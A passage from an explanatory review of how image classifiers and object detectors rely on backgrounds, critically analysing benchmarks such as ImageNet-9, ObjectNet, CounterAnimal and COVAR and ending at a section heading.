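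The nine classes of ImageNet-9 are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings, and pasted them onto the tiled backgrounds described earlier.

The test images came in three versions. In the same-class version, a dog goes onto the background of a randomly chosen dog photograph. In the random-class version, the background comes from a class picked at random. In the next-class version, it comes from the class that follows the object's own in a fixed order, so every dog might get a bird's background.

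The background gap is a model's accuracy on the same-class version minus its accuracy on the random-class version. The table shows the gap for two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on its photographs of the nine classes.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Whole photographs | Same class | Random class | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 |
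| The nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 |

The same-class version is the right baseline because pasting itself lowers scores. GrabCut leaves rough edges and sometimes a rim of the old background. Same-class composites go through the same processing as random-class ones, but without the misleading change of background, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect of pasting. Comparing random-class composites with whole photographs would instead show losses of 19.9 and 20.7 points, making the two networks seem to rely on backgrounds about equally. But the ImageNet network already loses 13.9 points when its objects move to another background of their own class, while the nine-class network loses only 6.4.

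The gap probably understates reliance on the background a little. A background drawn at random from nine classes should come from the object's own class about one time in nine, and counting only the wrong classes would raise the gap from 6.0 to about 6.8. Same-class backgrounds can also be a poor match, as when a seabird is pasted onto a forest, and the gap leaves out any accuracy lost this way. Next-class backgrounds never come from the object's own class, and they lowered the nine-class network's accuracy to 71.2%.

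Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why training on ImageNet more than halves the gap. They suspected that distinguishing many similar classes forces a network to rely on the object. But dividing the nine classes into 144 finer ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more photographs of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

This kind of test is hard to interpret without a baseline in which the objects have also been cut out and pasted. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) tested 13 models on unaltered photographs and on cut-out objects over new backgrounds. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 80.6% on the originals to 66.4% on real scenes and textures, and to 69.5% on white, black and noise backgrounds, which don't suggest any particular class. Most of the loss therefore came from damage to the object or from losing the original scene, and at most a few points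 came from misleading scenery.

Piekarek and Szyc also had people rate how well the objects in each class were preserved when they were cut out. In the best-rated classes, ResNet-152's accuracy fell by 9.3 points on real backgrounds, compared with 14.2 over all classes. Accuracy on maypoles, which had a low rating, fell from 98.4% to 10.2% on average across the models, perhaps because a maypole without its surroundings looks much like a plain pole. Accuracy on hooks rose from 35.9% to 44.7%, and to 67.3% on the abstract backgrounds, probably because cutting out the hooks removed other objects that the models had labeled instead.

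### The worst background and the average one

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful backgrounds, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that made the classifier predict the background's class. The average effect was much smaller. The nine-class ResNet-50 still classified 75.6% of images correctly when objects were placed on backgrounds from a random class.

The two figures differ because a worst-case search gets many attempts at each object and counts a single success. Suppose that every background fools the model on a given object with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* backgrounds succeeds is

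1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each background has an independent 1% chance of fooling the model (*p* = 1%), testing each object on one background fools the model on 1% of objects, but searching through 200 backgrounds per object finds one that fools it for about 87% of objects.

Real backgrounds are not independent, and some fool a model on many objects. The most effective insect background made the nine-class ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects. Choosing from all the insect backgrounds for each object raised this to about 67%, and the 87.5% comes from allowing backgrounds from every class. The rate rose because there were more backgrounds to try, while the network stayed the same. Worst-case rates from background collections of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

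The average is more useful when the backgrounds will vary in ordinary ways. The worst case matters more when someone can choose the background to cause a mistake, or when even a rare mistake would have serious consequences.

The earlier estimate that about 35% of images need their background is also an average, and it comes from a weaker network trained on the smaller set of ImageNet-9 photographs. The network could classify some of these images correctly from the background alone, but for the rest it needed both the object and the background. The original background misled the network in only about 3% of images.

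Pasting an object onto a new background can itself lower accuracy, which is another reason to think that 35% is too high. The network's accuracy was 86.0% on whole photographs, 73.8% on same-class composites and 53.6% on random-class composites. About 12 of the 32 points lost were therefore lost even when the new background came from the same class. Some images in the 35% may have been affected by the cutting, or by the loss of their particular scene, rather than by the loss of the right kind of background. The remaining 20 points, this network's background gap, are a safer estimate of how much the background's class mattered.

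### A mismatch chosen in advance

Searching for a hard background pairing separately for each model gives each model a different test, so the models' scores cannot be compared. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, therefore searched once, kept the resulting pairing fixed, and checked whether it was also hard for other classifiers and on other photographs.

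Li took eight kinds of object from COCO (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) and eight backgrounds (sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds). A pairing gives each kind of object a background that no other kind uses, which allows 8! = 40,320 pairings. Li then split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves of similar accuracy and let one half choose. For each object label *f* and background *b*, the effect of the background is

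*e*(*f*, *b*) = accuracy on *f* over *b* − accuracy on *f* over plain grey

averaged over the classifiers in that half. The hardest pairing is the one with the lowest total effect over the eight objects. It isn't always possible to give every object its own worst background. Cats, for example, did almost equally badly on grass and on sea, about 24 points below grey. Trucks did worst on sea, so the hardest pairing puts trucks on sea and cats on grass.

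Li then tested the other half of the classifiers, comparing their accuracy on the hardest pairing with their average accuracy over 200 random pairings. Only the combinations differ between pairings, and each cut-out object and piece of scenery appears equally often in all of them, so this comparison already removes much of the effect of pasting.

Li added a compositing check, which pastes each object back onto its own surroundings. If this changed a classifier's number of correct answers by more than 8 out of 800, Li excluded it from the result for that set of photographs. Because the check measures only the change in the total, changes in opposite directions cancel. PoolFormer-S24 passed on the first set with a net change of 7, even though pasting made 15 of its right answers wrong and 22 of its wrong answers right. The check may also miss the effect of seams, because an object returned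 to its own surroundings has hardly any visible seam, whereas an airplane pasted in front of a wall may have an obvious one. Stronger evidence that seams do not explain the result comes from softening or trimming the edges of the objects, which changed the result by no more than 0.3 points.

The held-out classifiers lost 7.4 points on the photographs used to choose the pairing. That pairing was the hardest of 40,320, so its measured difficulty partly reflects luck with those particular photographs. After allowing for the search, Li's lower bound on the loss was 1.3 points, too little to establish that the pairing was hard in general. Li then tested the same pairing on 1,600 new photographs. The 14 held-out classifiers that passed the check on these photographs averaged 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the chosen pairing, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. A third set of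 photographs gave a drop of 7.1 points.

The next table shows the drop on the new photographs for each object. The last column gives the share of that object's COCO training photographs that also show the background.

| Object and background | Drop in accuracy (points) | Photographs showing both |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane on building | 22.9 | 37% |
| Truck on sea | 13.9 | 2% |
| Bus on concrete wall | 6.9 | 19% |
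| Cat on grass | 6.4 | 5% |
| Horse on snow | 2.6 | 3% |
| Dog on sky | 1.3 | 18% |
| Train on tree | 0.2 | 60% |
| Car on clouds | −1.8 | 16% |

Airplanes and trucks account for 4.6 of the 6.6 points. When Li removed both objects and their two backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, with a lower bound of only 0.6. There is therefore good evidence that a hard pairing is also hard for new classifiers and on new photographs, but most of it concerns two combinations of object and background.

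Rarity does not explain which combinations are hard. Buildings appear in more than a third of airplane photographs, yet they cause the largest drop. One possible reason is that this share includes any photograph with at least one pixel of building, so a distant terminal is enough, but in the composites the building fills almost the whole background.

The scoring may also have made the recognition of some objects seem less dependent on the background than it was. The classifiers choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Li scored each object label by adding up the probabilities of all its classes. The dog label has 118 classes, while airplane has one. A classifier that spreads its probability widely will therefore tend to answer "dog", which could be why the classifiers recognized dogs about as well on every background as on grey.

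Li also chose a separate background for each object. This lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on the photographs used for the search but by only 2.8 on new ones. The smaller drop is unsurprising, because the new set contains different objects and scenery, and Li could transfer the choices only by position in the list. The tenth cat in the new set, for instance, got the scene with the same number as the one chosen for the original tenth cat. A rule such as "trucks on sea" can serve as a fixed test because, unlike a background chosen for one particular truck, it still applies to a new collection.

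### Degrees of mismatch

The tests so far compare a few kinds of background. Bersch and colleagues built ImageNet-OOC1k to measure how accuracy changes as an object and its background become less related. It has 1,137 photographs with the object removed by inpainting and 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes. For the main test, they pasted objects from all 918 classes onto 260 of the backgrounds, making 953,862 composites.

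Their measure of distance comes from the last layer of an image classifier. This layer has a row of weights for each class, and the score for a class depends on how well the features of the image line up with its row. Classes with similar rows respond to similar features. If *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are the rows for two classes, the distance between them is

*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) / (|*u*ᵢ| |*u*ⱼ|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the rows. Suppose each row has just two numbers, with (0.8, 0.6) for hen, (0.6, 0.8) for another bird and (−0.6, 0.8) for television. The distance from hen to the other bird is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, and the distance from hen to television is 1 − 0 = 1. Bersch and colleagues calculated these distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them.

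A background has no row of its own, so it takes the class of the object removed from it. The test therefore measures the distance between the removed object and the new one. A lawn that once held a dog would probably count as close to a wolf and far from a lawnmower, even though lawnmowers are more common on lawns than wolves are.

All 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested were less accurate on the 25 farthest ranks than on the 25 nearest. The drop ranged from 9 to 19 percentage points and averaged 14.5. This excludes the initial loss in accuracy from pasting, because even the nearest objects are in composites.

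The sizes and positions of the objects varied at random and were almost unrelated to distance. But some cut-outs are easier to recognise than others, and the easy ones might happen to be close to many backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the average difficulty of each cut-out and each background, along with size and placement. This reduced the average loss from 14.5 to 9.9 points, so these differences accounted for roughly a third of the original decline. Also adjusting for how sharply the object's edge stood out changed almost nothing.

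### Is the decline built into the measure?

Using classifiers' weights to define distance and then testing classifiers against it could be circular. Most directly, a model might do badly on distant backgrounds only because its own weights helped define "distant". Eight of the 35 tested models had contributed to the measure, and they lost 15.4 points on average. But six related models that had not contributed lost 17.2, and 21 models from other families lost 13.3.

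Bersch and colleagues also measured distance with one contributing classifier at a time. Seven of the eight classifiers lost an average of 11.4 points when their own weights defined the distance and 11.1 points when other classifiers' weights did. ResNet-101 was the exception, losing 24.3 points by its own measure and 10.9 by the others. The other 34 models also lost 20.5 points by ResNet-101's measure, so that measure seems to give larger losses in general, not just for ResNet-101.

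They then built new measures from three networks trained on images without labels: DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE. They trained a probe on each network, a single layer that predicts an image's ImageNet class from the network's features, and calculated the distances between classes from the probe's weights. For comparison, they also used DINOv2's features directly, counting two classes as close if their photographs had similar features.

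| Source of the distances | Average loss from nearest to farthest (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten classifiers | 14.5 |
| Probe on MAE | 12.5 |
| Probe on DINOv2 | 10.2 |
| Probe on DINOv1 | 8.1 |
| Similarity of photographs in DINOv2 | −2.2 |

When similarity was measured between photographs, accuracy first fell and then rose to slightly above its starting value. Two measures based on language gave similar results. One used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to compare class names. The other counted the steps between classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

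These checks rule out the simplest kind of circularity, in which each model fails a test built from that same model. A subtler kind remains, because every measure that produces a steady decline comes from a layer trained to separate the ImageNet classes. In such a layer, features that raise the score for hen also raise the score for any class with a similar row of weights. A hen's background should therefore help a model recognize a similar bird more than it helps with a television, almost by construction. The models do show this decline, but it is better described as interference between classes that classifiers treat as different. Bersch and colleagues call their measure semantic distance, but the two measures closest to ordinary meaning do not show a steady decline. Bersch and colleagues have not tested whether people would judge the same pairs to be far apart.

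### Backgrounds that reverse the trend

The steady decline is also an average, and results varied widely between backgrounds. For each of the 260 backgrounds, Bersch and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between distance and accuracy, which is −1 if accuracy falls with every increase in distance and 1 if it always rises. The correlation was −0.5 or lower for 129 backgrounds and above zero for 76. For 25 of those 76, it was above 0.5, so the models clearly did better with objects from more distant classes.

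Most of the backgrounds with a strong decline were natural scenes, while the reversals were more common in human settings such as rooms and streets. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes may create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but they leave the question open.

The difficulty of the objects might explain part of this pattern. The correlations for single backgrounds use raw accuracy, which isn't adjusted for how easy each cut-out is to recognise. If the object removed from a room was a household item, the nearest classes would be other household items and the farthest would include many animals. If the cut-out animals were easier to recognise, accuracy would rise with distance even if the model ignored the room. The same difference would exaggerate the decline in accuracy with distance for a forest from which an animal was removed. Recalculating the correlation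 for each background with adjusted accuracies would show how much of the reversal is due to context.

### Objects that the model finds and then loses

A model that misclassifies a composite may never have recognised the object, or it may have recognised the object but based its answer on the background. Bersch and colleagues investigated this in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. This kind of network divides the picture into square patches (196 here) and processes them in a series of blocks that share information between patches. An additional element, the CLS token, gathers information from all the patches, and the network uses it to produce its answer.

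To see what the patches contain, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the network's final classification layer to a single patch, as if that patch summarized the whole picture, and takes the most probable class. They did this for 75,000 composites at several depths in the network. They called a case "found but lost" if the logit lens gave the object's exact class for at least 20 patches but the network's final answer was wrong.

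ViT-B/16 answered 57.2% of the composites correctly. Another 14.1%, about a third of its errors, were found but lost. In the clearest successes, the number of patches classified as the object grew from about 2 in the early blocks to 142 at the end. In the found-but-lost cases, it reached only about 54. The correct class was still among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases, and it typically came second.

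The CLS token's prediction also seemed to move away from the object late in the network. Bersch and colleagues scored how close the token's predicted class was to the true one, with 100% for an exact match. In the found-but-lost cases, this score dropped from about 48% near the end of the network to 23% at the final layer, while a growing number of patches predicted the object.

Part of that drop probably comes from how the pictures were selected. The group contains only pictures that the network finally got wrong, so none of the final answers can score 100%, but some of the earlier ones could. Also, when a patch's output names the object, the evidence may not have come from that patch alone, because by the later blocks every patch has received information from the rest of the picture.

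The found-but-lost cases also don't explain most of the effect of distance. Their share changed only modestly as objects and backgrounds became less related. In most of the additional errors, fewer than 20 patches were classified as the object.

To check whether the lost answers were recoverable, Bersch and colleagues tried a simple correction that replaces the network's first choice with its second. It makes the swap only when three conditions hold:

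1. The two choices have nearly equal scores, with a difference below 1.0.
2. The patches that name the second choice are closer together than those that name the first. Their average distance from their own centre must be smaller by more than one patch width.
3. The two classes are more than 0.5 apart on the averaged distance scale, which avoids swaps between very similar classes.

The second condition relies on an object usually occupying one area of the picture, while evidence for the background's class tends to be scattered. In the second-to-last block, the second choice had a more compact group of patches than the first choice in about 82% of found-but-lost cases, compared with about 33% of clear successes.

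The correction recovered 4,277 found-but-lost answers and fixed 428 other errors, but it also made 456 correct answers wrong. The net gain is (4,277 + 428 − 456) / 75,000, or 5.7 percentage points. Since the researchers chose the thresholds on these same pictures, the gain on new ones could well be smaller. With the same thresholds, four other vision transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. In the smallest, ViT-S/16, the correction made more correct answers wrong than it recovered found-but-lost ones, and the net gain was positive only because it also fixed other errors.

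The correction helped ViT-B/16 with both closely related and distant backgrounds, so it does not specifically undo the effect of a mismatched scene. Some of the errors it fixes may also occur on ordinary photographs.

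## Testing on photographs of unusual places and viewpoints

Testers can avoid the seams in composite images by comparing ordinary photographs of the same kind of object in different places, but then they can't change the background alone. A polar bear photographed on grass is a different bear from the one on snow, and the light, distance and pose probably differ too. If a model does worse on the grass photographs, the background is only one of several possible reasons.

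### Camera traps in new places

A camera trap is a camera fixed in one spot in the wild that takes pictures when it senses heat or movement. The background stays nearly the same from picture to picture, and no photographer chooses the view. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained an Inception network on pictures from ten camera traps in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures the same ten cameras took on other days, and on pictures from nine other cameras. They kept to one region so that the species would stay the same. The table gives the percentage of pictures the network got wrong.

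| | Places seen in training | New places | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 19.06 | 41.04 | 21.98 |
| Pictures cropped to the animal | 8.14 | 19.56 | 11.42 |

Cropping, which removes most of the background, roughly halved the gap in percentage points. But cropping also makes every picture easier, as in the AlexNet experiment. In relative terms the gap did not shrink, since errors rose by 140% on the crops and by 115% on whole pictures. Some of the remaining gap may come from the strips of background inside each crop, and some from differences between the cameras, such as their height, their angle, and whether they use infrared light or a white flash.

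Part of the gap could also come from an advantage at the old places rather than a difficulty at the new ones. Each camera records its own mix of species, so a network that recognises a particular clearing can predict which animals are likely to appear there. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, which makes a general change in species an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out predictions based on the individual place.

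Training on all the cropped pictures from the same cameras, instead of a quarter of them, raised accuracy at new places by only 2.8 points. Object detectors' performance dropped less at new places. Their score for finding animals fell from about 77% to about 71%, and by less than one point when they used the most confident detection from each burst of pictures.

Accuracy losses are harder to interpret when a model is moved to a new region. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) attributes them both to changed backgrounds and to species the model has never seen. The two regions in *WildIng* (2026), the African savanna and the American Southwest, differ in their animals as well as their scenery.

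### Household objects in random rooms and poses

People usually photograph a kettle upright in a kitchen. To avoid such typical settings and viewpoints, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes under randomly assigned conditions. Each photograph had an assigned room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations. An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object. The workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and the final dataset kept 50,000. These show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

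Six ImageNet models published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for the classes the two datasets share. ResNet-152 got only 29% of the ObjectNet pictures right, while seven people averaged around 95% in a preliminary test. These figures describe models of that period, not current ones. Most of the objects are in the middle of the picture with little in front of them, so clutter doesn't explain the drop. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet pictures per class still brought it to only 50%.

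How much of the drop comes from the rooms is much less clear. Barbu and colleagues report a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst rotations, and 15 between the best and worst camera angles. But they ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging, and this produces a gap even if rooms make no difference. An average class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. At 29% accuracy, the standard error of the score for one room is

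√(0.29 × 0.71 / 40) ≈ 0.072, or 7.2 points

If a model were equally accurate in all four rooms, its best score would still beat its worst by an average of about 2.06 standard errors, or 14.8 points, by chance. The figure would be somewhat lower in practice because some classes are much easier than others, but chance could still account for most of the reported gap between rooms. The rooms are also fairly alike. ObjectNet includes kettles in bedrooms, for example, but not in very different settings such as beaches.

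Rotating an object changes how the object itself looks, so a model can fail on an unusual pose for reasons unrelated to the background. A teapot seen from below may have no visible spout or handle, and a model that can't name it might do just as badly if the background were plain grey. Separating the effects of pose and background requires pictures of the same poses in front of different backgrounds. ObjectNet's random assignment provides these in principle, but the dataset has only about 160 pictures per class for 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 combinations of room, angle and rotation, so any such comparison has to pool many classes.

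### CounterAnimal: common and uncommon settings

In photographs that were not staged, pose and background tend to change together. This is the main difficulty with CounterAnimal, a test set that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They built it to test CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions collected from the web and may therefore pick up different background cues than models trained on ImageNet do. The tests use zero-shot classification, in which the model compares a photograph with a sentence such as "A photo of a flamingo" for each possible class and chooses the best match, without training on labelled examples for the task.

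Wang and colleagues downloaded 300 to 800 photographs for each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. They discarded poor photographs, including those in which the animal was mostly hidden or small, and labelled the background of the rest by hand. Then they ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32, on all of them. If its accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, they kept the background where it did best as the common setting and the one where it did worst as the uncommon setting. This left 45 animal classes, with 7,174 photographs in common settings and 5,926 in uncommon ones. Some of the largest differences for that model were:

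| Animal | Common setting | Accuracy | Uncommon setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6 | Grass | 70.9 |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6 | Earth | 68.9 |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7 | Sky | 55.5 |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8 | Tree | 41.8 |

Over all 45 classes, this model lost 30.2 points between the two halves. That figure is inflated because the photographs were divided according to the model's own mistakes. But 20 other CLIP models also did worse in the uncommon settings, losing between 9.4 and 24.2 points, so the difference is not specific to one model. Wang and colleagues concluded that CLIP models in general rely on backgrounds.

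The selection step alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because it picks the background on which the model does worst, whatever the reason. A flamingo against the sky is probably flying with its neck stretched out, while one in water is standing. A vulture in a tree has usually folded its wings, and branches may partly hide it. These photographs could be harder even for a model that ignored the background.

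In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use the two halves of CounterAnimal as examples of typical and atypical backgrounds and look for a direction in a model's internal features that separates them. They then remove that direction to test whether the model becomes less dependent on backgrounds. If the halves also differ in pose, the direction will partly represent pose.

### What happens without the background

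Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested the conclusion by hiding the background in photographs from both common and uncommon settings. If the background caused the whole gap between the two, hiding it should bring the gap to zero. They used a segmentation program to divide each photograph into objects, then painted everything outside the chosen object grey, cropped the picture to the object and enlarged it. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. For a few other CLIP models it hardly changed. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that the photographs in common settings may simply be easier, by around 8 to 10 points.

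A further test used AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts a mask as an extra input marking where to focus. The gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is much weaker evidence about the photographs, because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole background. On Waterbirds, using the same masks, accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and scenery was 89.1% with AlphaCLIP and 96.0% with the grey background. AlphaCLIP therefore probably still uses some of the background outside the mask.

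Using grey backgrounds removed 6.5 of the 15.0 points in the gap, or 43%, which is compatible with a large effect of scenery. But part of this reduction may come from removing differences in scale, because cropping makes all the animals about the same size.

Other features of the method could exaggerate the remaining 8.5-point gap. A segmentation program may cut out a vulture behind branches less accurately than one against a clear sky, and bad masks would lower accuracy mainly in the uncommon half. Each photograph also has several masks, and Rubinstein and colleagues used the one for which CLIP gave the correct label the highest probability. For a polar bear, that could be a patch of snow, which would keep the helpful background in the common half. This seems to be rare, since the method chose something other than the bird in five of the 100 Waterbirds pictures they checked. Choosing the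 mask without using the correct label also gave nearly the same gap, 8.8 points.

### Which regions the wrong answers depend on

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined the mistakes in *Concept Regions Matter*. Like LIME, their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), makes a heat map for one label, but it hides groups of patches inside the network instead of painting over pixels.

1. CCI groups patches that CLIP represents with similar numbers into clusters, such as fur, grass and sky.
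2. It hides one cluster by preventing every layer of the network from using those patches.
3. It measures how far the match between the picture and the label falls, Δ*s*ₖ = *s* − *s*ₖ, where *s* is the original match and *s*ₖ the match without cluster *k*.
4. It divides each fall by the sum of all the falls, so that the importance of the clusters adds up to one.

A standard way to check a heat map is to replace its highest-ranked pixels with noise and measure how quickly the model's accuracy falls. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell faster with CCI's maps than with those of any other method Agarwal and colleagues tried, which is good evidence that CCI finds regions the model uses.

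For each wrong answer, the researchers made a map for the label CLIP ViT-B/16 had chosen and compared it with the animal's outline. If the map lay mainly on the background, they counted the mistake as background-driven. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Common settings | Uncommon settings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of all photographs | 32.1% | 46.6% |
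| Background-driven, as a share of wrong answers | 6.23% | 7.26% |
| Background-driven, as a share of all photographs | 2.0% | 3.4% |

By this count, mistakes driven by the background account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in accuracy between the halves. Confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, were far more common, making up about 60% of mistakes over the whole set. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that differences in accuracy between the halves are a poor measure of reliance on the background.

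But the count misses one of the main ways a background can matter. Suppose CLIP labels a polar bear on grass as a brown bear. The map for "brown bear" would highlight the animal, so the mistake would count as a confusion between similar animals. Yet snow behind the same bear might have changed the answer to "polar bear", in which case the mistake would depend on the background even though the evidence for the wrong label came from the bear. A count of mistakes also leaves out photographs that CLIP gets right because of the background, which raise accuracy in the common half. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' own examples, CLIP correctly names a water ouzel because of the water around it.

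CCI could also undercount background-driven mistakes for two technical reasons. It hides one cluster at a time, so a lawn split into two clusters may seem unimportant because the half still visible is enough to produce the same mistake. Its "foreground" outlines also deliberately include other prominent objects, such as a bucket next to the animal, so mistakes caused by these objects don't count as background-driven.

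Wang and colleagues' strongest argument for their reading comes from models trained on ImageNet. If the animals in uncommon settings were simply harder to recognise, CLIP and ImageNet models of similar ability should lose about the same amount. Most of the ImageNet models lost less, but many of them were also more accurate to begin with. A fairer comparison uses models with nearly equal accuracy in the common settings:

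| CLIP model | Common | Loss | ImageNet model | Common | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (LAION400M) | 80.9 | 17.6 | ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 (DFN2B) | 85.0 | 14.4 | ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| ViT-H/14 (DFN5B) | 88.6 | 9.4 | ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | 8.1 |

The CLIP models still lose more in these pairs, but only by about 1 to 4 points. This extra loss is consistent with CLIP having learned some background cues of its own. The larger, shared part of the loss could come from animals that are harder to recognize or from background cues that both kinds of model have learned, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

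Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they chose the background cue. They trained CLIP models further on pictures of nine kinds of object, each kind usually shown against its own background colour. When the researchers changed the colours, these models did no better than models trained in the ordinary way with labels. CLIP's training method therefore offers no special protection against background cues, but the experiment doesn't measure how many of the mistakes on CounterAnimal come from such cues.

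The background probably causes part of CounterAnimal's gap, but the gap does not measure how much a model relies on the background. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the 6.5 points from the grey-background test are a better rough estimate of that reliance than the full 15.0-point gap.

### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the causes, Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR, which uses edited pictures instead of unedited photographs to give more control over what changes. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and had Emu2, an AI image editor, place each object in 20 new scenes, such as a snowy landscape or a living room. They then made 11 more versions of each of these 33,000 pictures by changing the object's size, the viewpoint or the framing, or by flipping or rotating the picture, for a total of 396,000 pictures.

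CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points when only the background of the photographs was changed. It hardly fell for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

These pictures have no pasted edges, but an image editor can alter an animal even when instructed to leave it alone, and any such damage contributes to the 23.8-point figure. That figure averages over all 20 scenes, some of which suit the object, such as a savanna for a zebra. Comparing COVAR's suitable scenes with its unsuitable ones would be better, because it would cancel much of the effect of editing, as the same-class backgrounds do in ImageNet-9.

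COVAR also provides a check on CCI. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 47.8% of the pictures with new backgrounds, and CCI attributed 15.6% of those mistakes to the background. That is about 7.5% of all the pictures (0.478 × 0.156), less than a third of the 23.8-point drop. If the editor left the objects intact, the new backgrounds caused the whole drop and CCI missed most of their effect. If CCI's count is about right, most of the drop came from damage to the objects. So the low count for CounterAnimal is not enough to show that backgrounds hardly matter there.

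The other versions help distinguish unusual views from misleading scenery. This table is for the same model, and its last column again multiplies the share of wrong answers by the share that CCI attributes to the background. COVAR's comparison of 18 CLIP models belongs with the other model comparisons.

| Change to the picture | Wrong answers | Background-driven, share of wrong answers | Background-driven, share of all pictures |
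|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 47.8% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| New background and viewpoint | 73.9% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| New background and smaller object | 75.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

Changing the viewpoint and shrinking the object increased error by similar amounts, but apparently for different reasons. A new viewpoint added 26.1 points of error, of which CCI attributes only about 5 to the background. A smaller object added 27.2 points, of which it attributes about 18 to the background. In one example, CLIP recognised an African elephant on a railway track but called it a freight car once the elephant was smaller. Models would be expected to depend more on the background when an object is smaller, because the object shows less detail and the scenery fills more of the picture.

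The viewpoint result is less certain than the size result because another image generator, Zero123++, had to generate the sides of the object that the original photograph didn't show. If it distorted them, CLIP may have failed because of the distortion rather than the unusual viewpoint.

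## Testing object detectors by moving objects between scenes

An object detector learns from boxes that annotators drew around each object, whereas a classifier learns from one label for the whole photograph. The detector must also predict boxes itself, and training penalises it for putting a cow's box around a patch of grass. It might therefore seem less likely than a classifier to rely on context.

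Detectors use context because of how they process images. Most first compute features, numbers that describe the image at each place on a grid. The features at each place draw on a wide area of the image, so the features inside the box around a cow also reflect the grass outside it. Because the box is a rectangle, it usually contains some background too.

Boxes can also affect one another. Many detectors propose far more boxes than there are objects, then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it heavily. If a change in the picture lowers one box's score, a neighbouring box that it used to suppress may survive and suppress another.

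### The elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested detectors by pasting objects into scenes where they don't belong. They cut an object out of one COCO photograph along the annotators' outline and pasted it into another, leaving all other pixels unchanged. They then moved it across the scene in steps of 10 pixels, which gave about a thousand pictures for a typical photograph, and compared the detections with those in the unaltered scene.

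The best-known example in "The Elephant in the Room" moves an image of an elephant around a photo of a living room. The most accurate of the five detectors tested missed the elephant at many positions and called it a chair at one. Its detections of other objects also changed, including some that the elephant didn't touch. A cup and a book went undetected at some positions, and a chair was labeled a couch. In another scene, a pasted keyboard led the same detector to label a hot dog as a teddy bear.

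These examples show what can happen, not how often, because the researchers chose many of them by ranking pictures by the number of new labels. To measure the frequency, they slid objects across 29 images and matched each box on the original to a box with the same label on the edited picture. Each picture's score was

score = sum of the overlaps of matched boxes / number of boxes

where the overlap is 1 for identical boxes, and the number of boxes is the larger of the two pictures' counts, with one subtracted for the pasted object. The table gives the share of positions at which the score fell below a threshold.

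| Positions counted | Score below 0.5 | Score below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no other object | 4.5% | 9.0% |

The lower threshold misses many real changes. If one of ten objects vanishes and the other boxes stay the same, the score is 0.9, which counts as a change only at the 0.95 threshold. But that threshold also counts pictures in which the boxes only shift a little. The pasted object therefore probably caused a serious change to objects it didn't cover at between 4.5% and 9% of positions.

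### What could cause these effects

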